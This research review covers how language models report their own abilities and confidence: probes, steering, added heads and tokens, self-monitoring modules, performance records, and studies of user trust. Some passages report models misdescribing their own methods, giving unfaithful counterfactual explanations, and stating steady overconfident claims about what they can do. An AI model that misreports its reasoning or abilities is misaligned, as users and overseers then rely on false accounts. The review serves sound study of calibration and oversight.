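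Drift can also make a model look more self-aware than it is. After training, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behaviour on the demographic bias test rose by 0.22. But the correlation between the other models' average behaviour and Llama's also rose, by 0.13, because Llama had become more typical. Only the remaining 0.09 could reflect self-knowledge. The same subtraction leaves 0.29 for Gemma, 0.14 for DeepSeek and 0.07 for Qwen. Training did not consistently improve the models' predictions of their own sycophancy or exam performance.

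Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the training from *Looking Inward* on 30,000 examples. This raised Llama's accuracy at predicting single replies from 45.8 to 73.6 percent, but the average correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour rates rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Three other models showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that a property of one reply is already present in the activations, so training only has to connect it to the output. A rate across many situations, such as the one implied by "I can usually fix bugs like this", is not present there, so training can at most teach the model to associate a type of question with a number.

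### Whether stale labels matter

Zeng and colleagues also took most of their labels from the original model, and they report that recomputing the labels during training made no significant difference. In the best fine-tuning format, AUROC was 0.731 with the original labels and between 0.718 and 0.725 with recomputed ones. In reinforcement learning, however, scores were clearly lower with recomputed labels, at 0.51 to 0.67 compared with 0.70. They don't explain that drop.

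This need not conflict with the drift that Blandfort and Pawar found. Labels about edits compare two answers by the same model. If training leads a model to answer B instead of A both with and without the edit, its behaviour has changed but the label "the edit makes no difference" is still true. A label that gives the rate at which a model says yes becomes false if training changes that rate. The fine-tuning examples in the drift study also had models repeatedly state how often they say yes, which could affect how often they do, though nobody has tested this.

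The refresh was also a weak test. Each refresh covered at most 1,000 of nearly 17,000 fine-tuning records, so by the best checkpoint at most about one record in eight had been refreshed in that format. The MMLU-Pro results show that some behaviour did change. If Qwen had learned to report its original success rate on that exam, it would now overstate its performance by almost five points.

### Checking a model after this training

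These results suggest a procedure for developers who train a model on its own record:

1. Run the trained model on new prompts and score its self-reports against what it does now. Report how far its behaviour moved. If it moved a lot, go back to the original weights and train on the new record.
2. Count unreadable replies separately, and compare the readable ones with the best constant answer.
3. Test kinds of question that were not in the training data, including the claims that users will rely on. Good predictions about single replies don't establish that a model knows its success rate on a type of job.
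4. Train a second model of similar ability on the first one's record, then swap their roles. If each model predicts itself better, general ability can't explain the result. Questions about AI in general provide a further check.
5. Repeat the ordinary ability tests, because the training may have changed the abilities that the model is supposed to report.

Self-reports that fail the fourth check can still be useful, because a user who wants to know whether an edit will change an answer doesn't care where the prediction comes from. But in that case the developer could get the same prediction from another model, without retraining the one users depend on.

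## Adding read-outs, changing the network and supplying a record

Developers can give users a better account of a model's abilities without training the model to change its ordinary answers. They can measure the chance of success and show it beside the answer, build an estimator into the network, or put the relevant facts in the prompt. The account often improves because it no longer comes from the model's own judgement.

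### Printing a probe's estimate beside the answer

One way around a read-out gap is to report a probe's estimate directly. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) did this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* with Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to answer questions about future news events, such as which stadium will host a football match. The model reads the question, usually with a few news articles, then reasons, answers and gives a probability that it is right. That probability averages about 50 percent, but only about 37 percent of its answers are correct.

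The researchers built the probe as follows:

1. Run the forecaster once on each training question and have another model grade the answer ($y=1$ if right, 0 if wrong).
2. Record the activations $X$ from one layer while the forecaster reads the prompt and reasons.
3. Pool them into a summary $\phi(X)$ of fixed size, so that long and short texts can go through the same probe.
4. Compute $p=\sigma(\langle W,\phi(X)\rangle+b)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and choose $W$ and $b$ to minimise the average of $-[y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)]$.
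5. Keep the version with the lowest loss on a tenth of the training questions, set aside for this purpose.

They tried 756 combinations of 36 layers, three pooling methods and seven points in the text. The probe they chose reads layer 21 near the end of the reasoning. They seem to have chosen it partly by its scores on the test questions, which would slightly inflate those scores.

On 3,020 test answers, the probe's percentages matched actual accuracy more closely than the model's stated confidence did, with a calibration error of 0.044 compared with 0.093. The probe was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.756 compared with 0.758 for stated confidence.

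Suppose a ticket costs 80 cents and pays a dollar if a forecast comes true. Forecasts that the model rated 93 percent likely came true 70 percent of the time, so a buyer who trusted that rating would expect to gain 13 cents per ticket but would lose 10 on average. The probe helps this buyer, but it hardly helps an editor who only wants to find the most doubtful fifth of the forecasts.

Recalibration, a simpler fix, might have worked as well. A developer could replace every stated 93 with 70, every 75 with 44, and so on down the scale. This requires graded answers but no access to activations, and it leaves the AUROC unchanged as long as the numbers keep their order. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that activations contain more information than the model can put into words, but the result for this forecaster doesn't establish that. The two measures could still make different mistakes, in which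 case combining them would work better than using either alone.

Results from two other models are better evidence of extra information. For GLM-4.5-Air, the probe raised AUROC from 0.691 to 0.783 and cut calibration error from 0.255 to 0.102. The AUROC gain remained after the researchers removed cases where the reasoning stated a probability that the probe could have picked up. For the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, calibration error fell from 0.287 to 0.054, but the AUROC gain was uncertain after a similar check.

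Sarfati and colleagues compared a probe with recalibrated stated confidence in mathematics, using a Qwen3 8B model already trained for calibration. The probe had the best AUROC, 0.929 against 0.865 for the next-best measure. Recalibrated stated confidence had the lower calibration error, 0.125 against 0.143. It therefore makes sense to try recalibration first and add a probe if the probe separates successes from failures better.

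On the forecasting questions, probes that read only the prompt reached an AUROC of about 0.76, so most of the signal was present before the model began to answer. Such a probe gives every attempt at a question the same score, as a feasibility judgement requires.

Probes also need examples of failure, but a strong model may correctly answer most of the questions that developers have answers for. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) alters a copy of the model to make it uncertain on easy questions, trains the probe on that copy, then applies the probe to the original model on hard questions. This method relies on artificial and real uncertainty looking similar in the activations.

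### Read-outs that cost nothing, and how they fail

The read-out that takes the least extra work is the average probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer, which requires no training and no second run. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested it on two models of about 2 billion parameters that had to identify food in photographs. One of them, Qwen2-VL, stated an average confidence of 87 to 90 percent whatever the condition of the photos. On photos with heavy glare, its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.91, against 0.69 for stated confidence. The gap was larger on clean photos, 0.92 against 0.49, but the model got 99 of those 100 right, so both figures depend on a single mistake.

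In very dark photos, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 99 to 22 percent, while its average token probability fell by less than 6 percentage points. Recalibrating the probabilities using clean photos raised the calibration error on the dark ones from 0.65 to 0.76. Ferdous recommends checking the quality of the image before it reaches the model.

The forecasting probe had a milder version of this problem. Its calibration error rose from 0.044 to 0.064 on questions from a sports site and to 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera. It was still better calibrated than stated confidence, which had errors of 0.089 and 0.178 respectively, but its original error did not predict its error on the new questions well.

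### Steering the stated number

Miao and Ungar make the model itself state the probe's estimate. Their method has two stages. In the first, their accuracy probe predicts the success rate on a question. In the second, a separate run asks the model only for a confidence rating, and the researchers add a multiple of the confidence direction to its activations:

$$\tilde h=h+\alpha_q\,\hat v$$

Here $\hat v$ is the direction, scaled to the usual size of the activations, and $\alpha_q$ is the strength for question $q$. To choose $\alpha_q$, they tried strengths from −2 to 2 on other questions and recorded the average confidence each produced. If a strength of −0.5 gave an average of 30 percent, they used −0.5 whenever the probe predicted 30 percent.

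The table gives the calibration error on maths problems, in percentage points.

| Model | Ordinary rating | Steered rating | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 3.7 | 4.0-fold |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 | 3.3 | 10.6-fold |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.0 | 10.7 | 3.4-fold |

Miao and Ungar describe the improvement as 4- to 7-fold, but their figures range from 3.4- to 10.6-fold. The method requires a second pass for every question. That pass is short because the model writes only a rating, but the researchers averaged 50 steered ratings per question, so a product that took only one would give noisier numbers.

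Steering can't make the rating more informative than the probe that sets the target. If the probe predicts 30 percent, steering can at best make the model output 30 percent, and a program could print that number directly. The paper's comparison omits this option. Steering might be worthwhile if lower confidence also made the model answer more cautiously, but here the rating and the answer come from separate runs.

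The method may also be harder to use on finished assistants. The results above seem to come from base models. When Miao and Ungar applied a base model's confidence direction to the assistant version of Llama, its average confidence was 88 percent without steering, 86 percent at a strength of −0.25 and 39 percent at −0.5. Most of the drop came between the last two settings, so a small error in strength could change the rating a lot. Qwen's confidence moved too little. A direction built from maths problems kept its confidence on trivia between 53 and 64 percent over the strengths tested, so none of them could bring it down to a target of, say, 20 percent.

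### Added heads and tokens

Kadavath and colleagues made an early change to the network by adding a value head. They fine-tuned the whole model along with the head, so the training could change the network itself, which training a probe doesn't do. After training on trivia alone, the head gave probabilities that were mostly too low on other kinds of task. Adding arithmetic, story completion and programming to the training raised its AUROC on school maths problems, which were not in the training data, from 0.624 to 0.752.

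*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor et al., 2024) found that many models could learn to estimate both their own uncertainty and that of other models.

Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, gave models a new token that means "I don't know". Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct next token. Their method also shifts probability to the new token wherever the model's prediction is wrong. The trained models expressed uncertainty where they had previously made mistakes, but they also lost a small amount of knowledge.

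*Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* (2024) instead adds two tokens, for "confident" and "unconfident", and fine-tunes the model to produce the one that matches whether its answer is correct. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) puts a token for "refuse" or "respond" at the start of each reply. Developers can then adjust how often the model refuses, without retraining it, by adding a bias $\beta$ to the refusal token's score. This multiplies the odds of "refuse" against "respond" by $e^{\beta}$. If the model gives "refuse" a probability of 20 percent, a bias of 1.39 raises it to 50 percent.

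The adjustment changes how often a model answers overall. If the token's probability doesn't correlate with the model's mistakes, a stricter setting withholds more answers, whether they are right or wrong.

### Self-monitoring modules

Newer designs read more of the network than a single layer at a single token. In *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) built Gnosis, a module with about 5 million parameters, and attached it to models with 1.7 to 20 billion parameters, whose weights stayed fixed. Gnosis reads the attention maps, which record how much each token draws on each earlier one, and the last layer's activations for the whole text. It compresses both to a fixed size and outputs the probability that the answer is correct.

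On Qwen3 1.7B, Gnosis reached an AUROC of 0.95 for competition maths, 0.87 for trivia and 0.80 for the general exam MMLU-Pro. A simple probe scored 0.86, 0.71 and 0.69 on the same tests. Gnosis took about 25 milliseconds per answer, however long the answer was, while a separate 8-billion-parameter grading model took 0.9 to 2.5 seconds.

Gnosis's advantage was less clear on the largest model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judged the answers without access to the model's internal states, beat Gnosis there on maths (0.92 against 0.85) and MMLU-Pro (0.78 against 0.75), but not on trivia.

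Much of what Ghasemabadi and Niu's module detects is common to related models, although they call it a self-awareness mechanism. They trained one copy on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 and used it, unchanged, to judge a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. It scored 0.93, 0.86 and 0.81 on the three subjects, close to the 0.96, 0.89 and 0.82 of a module trained on the larger model itself. Developers could therefore train one module for a whole family of models, but such a module has learned little about any particular member.

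Researchers have also looked for such signals in looped models, which pass their activations through the same layers several times before producing a token. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on one to predict, from the first 48 tokens of reasoning and before the model had stated an answer, whether the answer would be correct. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, but this estimate is rough because the test set contained only 45 wrong answers. A fine-tuned language model also predicted correctness better than the probe did. It therefore isn't clear that looping helps a model monitor itself.

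In their survey, Liu and colleagues list two more designs, the State Stream Transformer and the 4-billion-parameter SAGE-nano, and warn that empirical support for such methods can be limited. None of these studies tests a self-monitoring module in a frontier model. The largest network with Gnosis attached has 20 billion parameters, making it smaller than the 52-billion-parameter model to which Kadavath and colleagues added a value head in 2022.

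### Feeding the signal back to the model

Feeding a read-out back into the model could also let it stop and correct itself when failure looks likely. Goel and colleagues tested three ways to act on a probe that detects errors in multi-step arithmetic. Telling the model to recheck its work or having it redo the previous step broke correct solutions about as often as it fixed wrong ones. Sampling several continuations and keeping the one whose activations looked least like an error worked better. On Llama 3.1 8B, this fixed four wrong solutions and broke none, which is promising, though four is a very small number.

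Models can rely too heavily on such a signal. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), the confidence that models stated while solving a problem didn't indicate whether they had made errors. For Phi-4, the largest at 14.7 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.500, no better than chance. Yet when the researchers inserted a statement of low confidence into the text, the models backtracked even when their work so far was correct, and their accuracy dropped substantially. A false alarm from a monitor can therefore cause a model to fail at a problem it would otherwise have solved.

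### Putting facts about the model in the prompt

The simplest remedy is to describe the model in its system prompt, the instructions the operator gives it. The prompt can include the model's name and version, the date its knowledge ends, the tools connected to it and what it cannot do. When a user asks whether it can browse the web, the model can then repeat a supplied fact instead of relying on what AI assistants usually say.

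This can make answers far more stable. Take the model from the start of the report that answers "Yes" with a probability of 55 percent, and suppose that rewording the question lowers this to 45 percent. The answers to the two wordings differ about half the time. Now suppose that adding a line to the prompt stating that the tool is available raises the score of "Yes" by 4 relative to "No". The probabilities become 98.5 and 97.8 percent, and the answers differ less than 4 percent of the time. The rewording still changes the scores by the same amount, but it rarely changes the answer because the probability of "Yes" is no longer near 50 percent. A false line that raised the score by the same amount would make the answers just as stable.

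Estimates of success also depend on what is in the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues asked a 52-billion-parameter model which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and its value head gave an 18 percent chance that the model knew the answer. With a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame in the prompt, the estimate rose to 78 percent, although the head had been trained only on questions without supporting documents. Correct hints for maths problems also raised the estimates, and hints leading to a wrong answer raised them by a smaller amount.

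Describing a model's abilities in its prompt doesn't give it new access to itself. The model reads "You can run Python" the same way it reads a sentence about Idaho, and another model with the same prompt could make the same claim. A prompt in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) tells the model that it has "perfect privileged access to your internal confidence", but this doesn't connect any activations to the output that weren't connected before. Prompts in this style can still help a model use the access it already has. Liu and colleagues report that such prompts moderately improve the match between a model's stated confidence and its internal uncertainty.

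### Supplying a record of past results

A system prompt can say that a model has a Python tool, but not how often it fixes a bug. For that, the software can store past tasks with their outcomes and look up similar ones when a new task arrives. If $N_k(x)$ is the set of the $k$ stored tasks most similar to the new task $x$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a success, a simple forecast is

$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in N_k(x)}y_i$$

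With ten similar tasks, chance alone can easily move this figure by 15 percentage points. Including more tasks reduces the noise, but the added tasks are less similar. The record can also be biased. If users delegate only the tasks that the model predicts it can do, the record will contain no results for the rest.

The program can show users the forecast directly or put it in the prompt for the model to repeat. A visible record made several models more careful in the contract experiment, but feedback doesn't always make confidence more accurate. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could distinguish items they had been shown earlier from items they had imagined. Feedback lowered their confidence and reversed its relationship with accuracy, so that higher confidence went with less accurate judgements.

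A record goes out of date when developers update the model, remove a tool or give it a different kind of work. Suppose the record shows 620 successes in 1,000 attempts, and an update then raises the true success rate to 80 percent. If the model succeeds in 40 of its next 50 attempts, the combined record is 660 out of 1,050, or 63 percent. A model that repeats this figure will give consistent estimates that are 17 points too low. If the update had lowered the success rate instead, the older results would keep the estimates too high.

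The model may not notice that anything is wrong. When Sarfati and colleagues added one misleading article to each forecasting prompt, the forecaster adopted the article's claims and cited them on 81 percent of 489 questions. A false entry in a performance record would probably be just as persuasive. The software should therefore store the model version, the tools and the type of task with every result, and start a new count when any of them changes. It can also compare recent results with the older rate. In the example, 40 successes in 50 attempts are about two and a half standard errors above the 31 expected at a 62 percent success rate, enough to justify discarding the old figure.

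### Choosing among the remedies

"Graded answers" are the model's past answers, marked right or wrong. The failure sign is what a developer should look for once the remedy is in use.

| Remedy | Access needed | Cost | Evidence | Failure sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate stated confidence | Replies and graded answers | Very low | Lower calibration error than a probe in one maths test on an 8B model | Errors grow on new kinds of input; AUROC stays near 0.5 |
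| Token probability | Output probabilities | Almost none | Beat stated confidence in a 2B model, with few errors to judge by | Stays high while accuracy falls |
| Probe | Activations and graded answers | Training a small classifier | Better calibration in three forecasting models; clearly better AUROC in one | No better than recalibrated confidence or the wording of the question |
| Steering | Ability to change activations | A second pass, with 50 ratings per question in the study | 3.4- to 10.6-fold lower error on maths in three 7–8B models | Ratings miss the probe's target, or jump after a small change in strength |
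| Value head | Weights and graded answers | Fine-tuning the whole model | Models up to 52B | Probabilities too low or too high on tasks outside the training data |
| Tokens for doubt or refusal | Weights and graded answers or refusals | Fine-tuning | Studies from 2024 | The model withholds right answers as often as wrong ones |
| Self-monitoring module | Activations and attention maps | Training 5M parameters; about 25 ms per answer | Models of 1.7–20B | An outside judge predicts errors better |
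| Facts in the system prompt | The prompt | Keeping the facts up to date | Indirect, from supplied articles and hints | Claims stay the same after a tool is removed |
| Performance record | Stored tasks and graded results | Grading, storage and lookup | Some models grew more cautious after failures | Recent results differ from the recorded rate |

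## Deciding how far consistent self-reports support explanation and trust

The value of a steadier account of a model's abilities depends on how people use it. Kale and Nadadur expect consistency to make models more explainable and more trustworthy. Liu and colleagues make a similar case for self-monitoring in general. They suggest that people could ask a model about its beliefs, goals and thought processes instead of analysing its internals, and that users could rely on a model more wisely if it conveyed its uncertainty well. But consistent self-reports do not guarantee that the model is right about what produced its answers, which it must be for the reports to explain them. Nor do they guarantee that people will rely on the model more when it is right than when it is wrong, as the hope about trust requires.

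### Plausible, stable and faithful explanations

A model asked why it gave an answer nearly always produces a plausible explanation, meaning one that a reader finds convincing. The explanation is stable if the model gives the same one when the question is repeated or reworded, which is all that consistency tests measure. It is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the answer.

Suppose a model solves 60 percent of a set of problems by method A and the rest by a shortcut, but always says it used method A. Its explanations are consistent, but 40 percent of them are false. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly misreported its method when it claimed to have carried the 1 in a sum it had worked out another way.

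A second model might report the shortcut in 40 percent of the cases where it uses one. Its explanations are inconsistent, but 76 percent of them are true. Training that rewards consistent explanations would push it towards always giving its more common answer, method A, which would lower the share of true explanations to 60 percent.

To test faithfulness, researchers have to change the supposed cause and see whether the model's answer changes as the explanation implies.

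### Edits that models say would change their answers

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, ran this test on explanations of the form "if this had been different, I would have answered differently". In their example, a model predicts a high risk of heart disease for a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135. When a doctor asks what would have led it to predict a low risk, the model replies that a pressure of 110 would have.

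The researchers built three prediction tasks small enough to test every possible case. Models had to predict whether a person earns more than \$50,000 (from age and education), whether a house costs more than \$1.5 million (from its area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors), and whether a patient has heart disease (from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol). Each task has between 1,600 and 1,936 possible cases. Seven models made a prediction for every case, which showed where each model's answer changes. Each model then proposed an edit to each case, and the researchers checked what it predicted for the edited version in a fresh conversation.

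An edit is valid if it flips the prediction and minimal if no smaller edit would do so. To measure size, Mayne and colleagues divided the change in each feature by that feature's range and averaged over the features. If $z$ is the original case, $z'$ the edited one and $z^*$ the nearest case with the opposite prediction, the excess distance is

$$\text{ED}=d(z,z')-d(z,z^*)$$

For example, adding one bedroom might flip the prediction for a house of 5,000 square feet with three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors. That edit has a distance of 0.06. If the model instead proposes the largest house in the data, the distance is 0.59 and the excess is 0.53.

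When the prompt asked only for an edit that would change the prediction, OpenAI's o3 gave a valid one every time. But its edits were larger than necessary, with an average excess distance of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease. When it had to raise a house's predicted price above the limit, it proposed the largest house in the data in 46 percent of cases. That edit would change the prediction, but proposing it takes no special knowledge of the model. Across all models and tasks, only 3 percent of the edits were the smallest possible.

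When the prompt asked for the smallest edit, the edits shrank and most of them no longer changed the model's prediction. On the income task, average validity fell from 97 to 36 percent. Over all three tasks, the models found a smallest edit in only 15 percent of cases. A doctor relying on such an answer would often hear that a small drop in blood pressure would have changed the prediction when it would not have.

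Mayne and colleagues ruled out some benign explanations for these failures. They reworded the income task 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91 percent of its invalid edits stayed invalid under every version, so a shifting boundary was not the cause. Difficulty in comparing distances doesn't explain the results for o3, which picked the closest of four cases in all 1,000 trials. The reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 70B is more informative about the cause. In the 30 samples the researchers read, the model never tried to predict its own response and often wrote about the boundary as if it belonged to another model. Telling it to predict its own behavior raised validity only from 21 to 23 percent.

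These explanations would have passed a stability test, at least on average. Across 20 wordings of the request, Llama's validity and excess distance on the house task hardly changed, and no wording produced edits that were both valid and minimal. Individual edits may still have varied. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### How readers respond to stated confidence

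Readers can trust an account more than they should if they take the wrong cues from it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. The models' token probabilities, which readers could not see, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the readers' estimates reached only about 0.59 to 0.60.

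In a second experiment, the explanations expressed low, medium or high confidence, with openings such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". Readers were more confident at each higher level. They were also more confident when the explanations were longer, although the extra text didn't help them spot errors. Their AUROC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of confidence.

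The researchers then simulated honest wording by keeping only the judgements in which the wording matched the model's token probability. Readers' confidence was closer to the real success rate and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But on the multiple-choice questions, where readers also chose an answer, their choices did not become more accurate, because most of them knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Honest wording is therefore most useful to people who can check an answer or ask someone else.

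Newer studies disagree about how strongly stated confidence affects people. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own decisions from 1 to 7. Ratings were about 0.25 points higher when the AI expressed high rather than low certainty, but only about 0.14 points higher when its advice was right rather than wrong. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that an AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched their answers, and that its effect depended on the quality of the explanation. Even a well-calibrated confidence estimate may therefore fail to guide readers. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) argues that, across the field, calibration tests are often not enough to reveal the risk of overreliance.

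### Why a steady overclaim is hard to notice

Suppose two models each succeed at 60 percent of tasks, and neither can tell which tasks those are. One says "I can do that" every time, and the other says it 80 percent of the time at random. A user asks each model twice about five tasks. The chance that the second model never contradicts itself is

$$(0.8^2+0.2^2)^5\approx0.15$$

so the user has an 85 percent chance of catching a contradiction before anyone has attempted a task. The first model never contradicts itself, so the user has no warning that it will fail at 40 percent of what it accepts.

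People seem to use inconsistencies in a model's explanation as a warning that it is unreliable, according to *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). A developer who trains away the inconsistencies without correcting the errors removes that warning.

The steady model loses its advantage once users see its results. After five attempts, there is a 92 percent chance that the user has seen it fail at least once. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, showed how much this feedback matters. People discussed reasoning questions with an assistant that had been instructed to argue for a particular answer. If they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed an assistant with a record of good advice 67 percent of the time and one with a record of bad advice 21 percent of the time. Without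 feedback, they followed the good assistant 38 percent of the time and the bad one 48 percent. The questions were hard (students in a pretest got only 47 percent of them right), so people had little chance of detecting bad advice by themselves.

Consistency can help people correct for an AI's overconfidence if they get feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged from an AI's stated confidence whether its answer was correct, and learned the result after each of 50 rounds. The AI was right half the time. In the overconfident version, its typical confidence was 88 percent when it was right and 50 percent when it was wrong. People accepted 62 percent of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds but only 19 percent in the last ten. They had learned to discount the stated confidence, which works only if the AI keeps exaggerating by the same amount.

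The confidence distributions in this experiment imply an AUROC above 0.99, so confidence separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones far better than most real models' stated confidence does. Users of real models would have less to learn from. Even with such a clear signal, 44 percent of participants never learned to judge the AI well when high confidence meant it was probably wrong.

None of these experiments directly compared a steady self-report with a wavering one, and all of them were about answers or advice rather than claims about ability. The idea that a steady overclaim is more dangerous than a wavering one is therefore an inference, and it applies mainly to users who rarely find out whether the model was right.

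### Agreement across contexts as evidence

The best case for consistency concerns a model's answers to the task itself. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tested whether answers that survive a change of context are more likely to be right. They put a harmless sentence on the same topic in front of each question. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they wrote that an artist might release an EP during any year of their career. They sampled 30 answers without such sentences and 30 with them, then calculated a score called C3, for cross-contextual consistency:

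$$\text{C3}(x)=1-D\big(P(Y\mid x),\,P^{\mathcal E}(Y\mid x)\big)$$

$P(Y\mid x)$ is the distribution of answers to the original question $x$, $P^{\mathcal E}(Y\mid x)$ is the distribution with the added sentences, and $D$ is a distance between the two, scaled from 0 to 1.

The table gives the AUROC of C3 and three alternatives for separating right from wrong answers, averaged over 16 models.

| Test | Stated confidence | Agreement across paraphrases | Agreement across repeats | C3 |
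|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| School maths | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Statistics exam | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Long factual texts | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Programming | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Short factual questions | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

C3 was the best measure on all six tests, and stated confidence was close to useless. Repeating the question achieves most of the gain without the added sentences, averaging 0.76, compared with 0.80 for C3 and 0.51 for stated confidence. Wu and colleagues suspect that paraphrasing did slightly worse because rewording can change what a question means.

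C3 doesn't detect errors that a model repeats in every context, and on some questions, especially in the statistics exam, the models gave the same wrong answer every time. Its formula also gives a high score to a model that guesses evenly among four options both with and without the added sentence, because the two distributions are identical.

These results don't transfer directly to feasibility judgements, where wrong answers can't vary the way wrong song titles do. C3's two lowest scores come from the two multiple-choice tests, which fits this explanation, although those tests differ from the others in many ways. Having a model attempt a task several times and comparing the results is probably a better way to find out whether it can do the task than asking it several times.

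### Stable answers about behaviour

A model's answers to questionnaires about its habits can be stable without being accurate. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave personality questionnaires to six models before and after post-training. Post-training reduced the variability of the answers by 40 percent for the five standard personality traits, such as openness and agreeableness, and by 45 percent for self-regulation.

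The researchers then gave 12 post-trained models tasks that measure risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty and sycophancy. About 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those ran in the direction that psychologists find in people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. A prompt that told the models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-rated agreeableness but had almost no effect on their sycophancy.

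The test may have been too strict, because even in people, broad traits only weakly predict particular actions. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 11 models what they intended to do in a specific task that followed. The table shows how well their stated intentions correlated with their behaviour within one conversation and across separate ones.

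| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The sycophancy result shows why an assessor should separate the two. The models' self-reports were fairly stable between the settings (a correlation of +0.59), but their behaviour was not (−0.02). Answering the questionnaire seems to have influenced what the models did next, so the match in the first column came partly from the test itself. On implicit bias, the self-reports predicted behaviour in the wrong direction. Models that stated a stronger intention to avoid bias made more stereotyped associations.

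Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive overall correlation between their self-reports and their behaviour in separate conversations. Giving the models personas made their self-reports steadier in 75 percent of model-task combinations but did not make the other nine models' self-reports predict their behaviour.

The choice of judge can also hide a mismatch between how models describe themselves and how they behave. In the questionnaire study by Contreras, the models' scores were almost identical across repeats, with correlations of at least 0.965. Their claims to be responsive correlated at 0.53 with other language models' ratings of their replies, but at only 0.18 with human ratings. Although this difference only just reached statistical significance, someone who relied on model judges would have accepted self-reports that human readers did not confirm.

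### What a rating from 0 to 9 measures

Asking a model to rate its state can change that state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) trained probes for four emotional states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity) in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They ran 100 ten-turn conversations with each model and, at every turn, asked it questions such as how happy it was from 0 to 9. They left these questions out of the rest of the conversation so that one rating could not affect the next.

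The ratings were only weakly related to the models' activations before the question. Even where the relationship was positive and statistically significant, the probe's earlier reading explained on average 2.0 percent of the variation in ratings, compared with 13.6 percent for a reading taken after the question. The question shifted the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did a neutral question about the length of the last reply.

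The ratings were not very specific either. A rating fit the probe for its own emotion better than it fit the other three in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and emotion. Models' ratings of their own state correlated with their ratings of the user's state almost as strongly as with their ratings of "the assistant". Larger models' ratings did not track the earlier state any better.

Stated confidence may work differently, since Kumaran and colleagues found that one of the same models, Gemma 3 27B, evaluates its answer before anyone asks for a rating. But an assessor can't assume that a number describes the model's state before the question, even if the number is the same every time.

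### A procedure for assessors

An assessor can begin the same way for every use:

1. Name the decision that the self-report will inform, and the exact model version, tools and system prompt it concerns.
2. Collect tasks or situations from real use. Ask for the self-report in a fresh conversation, in at least two wordings, and measure the outcome in another.
3. Compare the self-report with cheap alternatives: the best constant answer, a record of past results, another model's forecast, and the same question about AI in general.
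4. Apply the requirements in the table.

| Use | Properties to show | Test | When to measure directly instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing a task | Discrimination, and consistency near the cutoff; specificity when choosing between models | AUROC of forecasts made before the attempt; share of decisions that flip when the wording changes | When checking a finished attempt is cheap, as with code that has automated tests |
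| Showing confidence to a user | Calibration, discrimination, and consistency across users' wordings | Calibration error and AUROC on users' own kinds of question, then a trial of whether readers rely more on right answers | When mistakes are costly and users can neither check answers nor learn the results |
| Auditing behaviour | Specificity, and calibration of the reported rates | Match with rates measured in separate conversations and rated by people | For any finding about how often a behaviour occurs; self-reports can only suggest what to test |
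| Supporting a safety claim | All four together would not be enough | Many trials in realistic conditions | Always |

A forecast that only recognises hard tasks can work well for deciding whether to route a task to a model or a person. Choosing between two models that struggle with the same tasks requires forecasts specific to each model, because a forecast based only on difficulty will be low for both.

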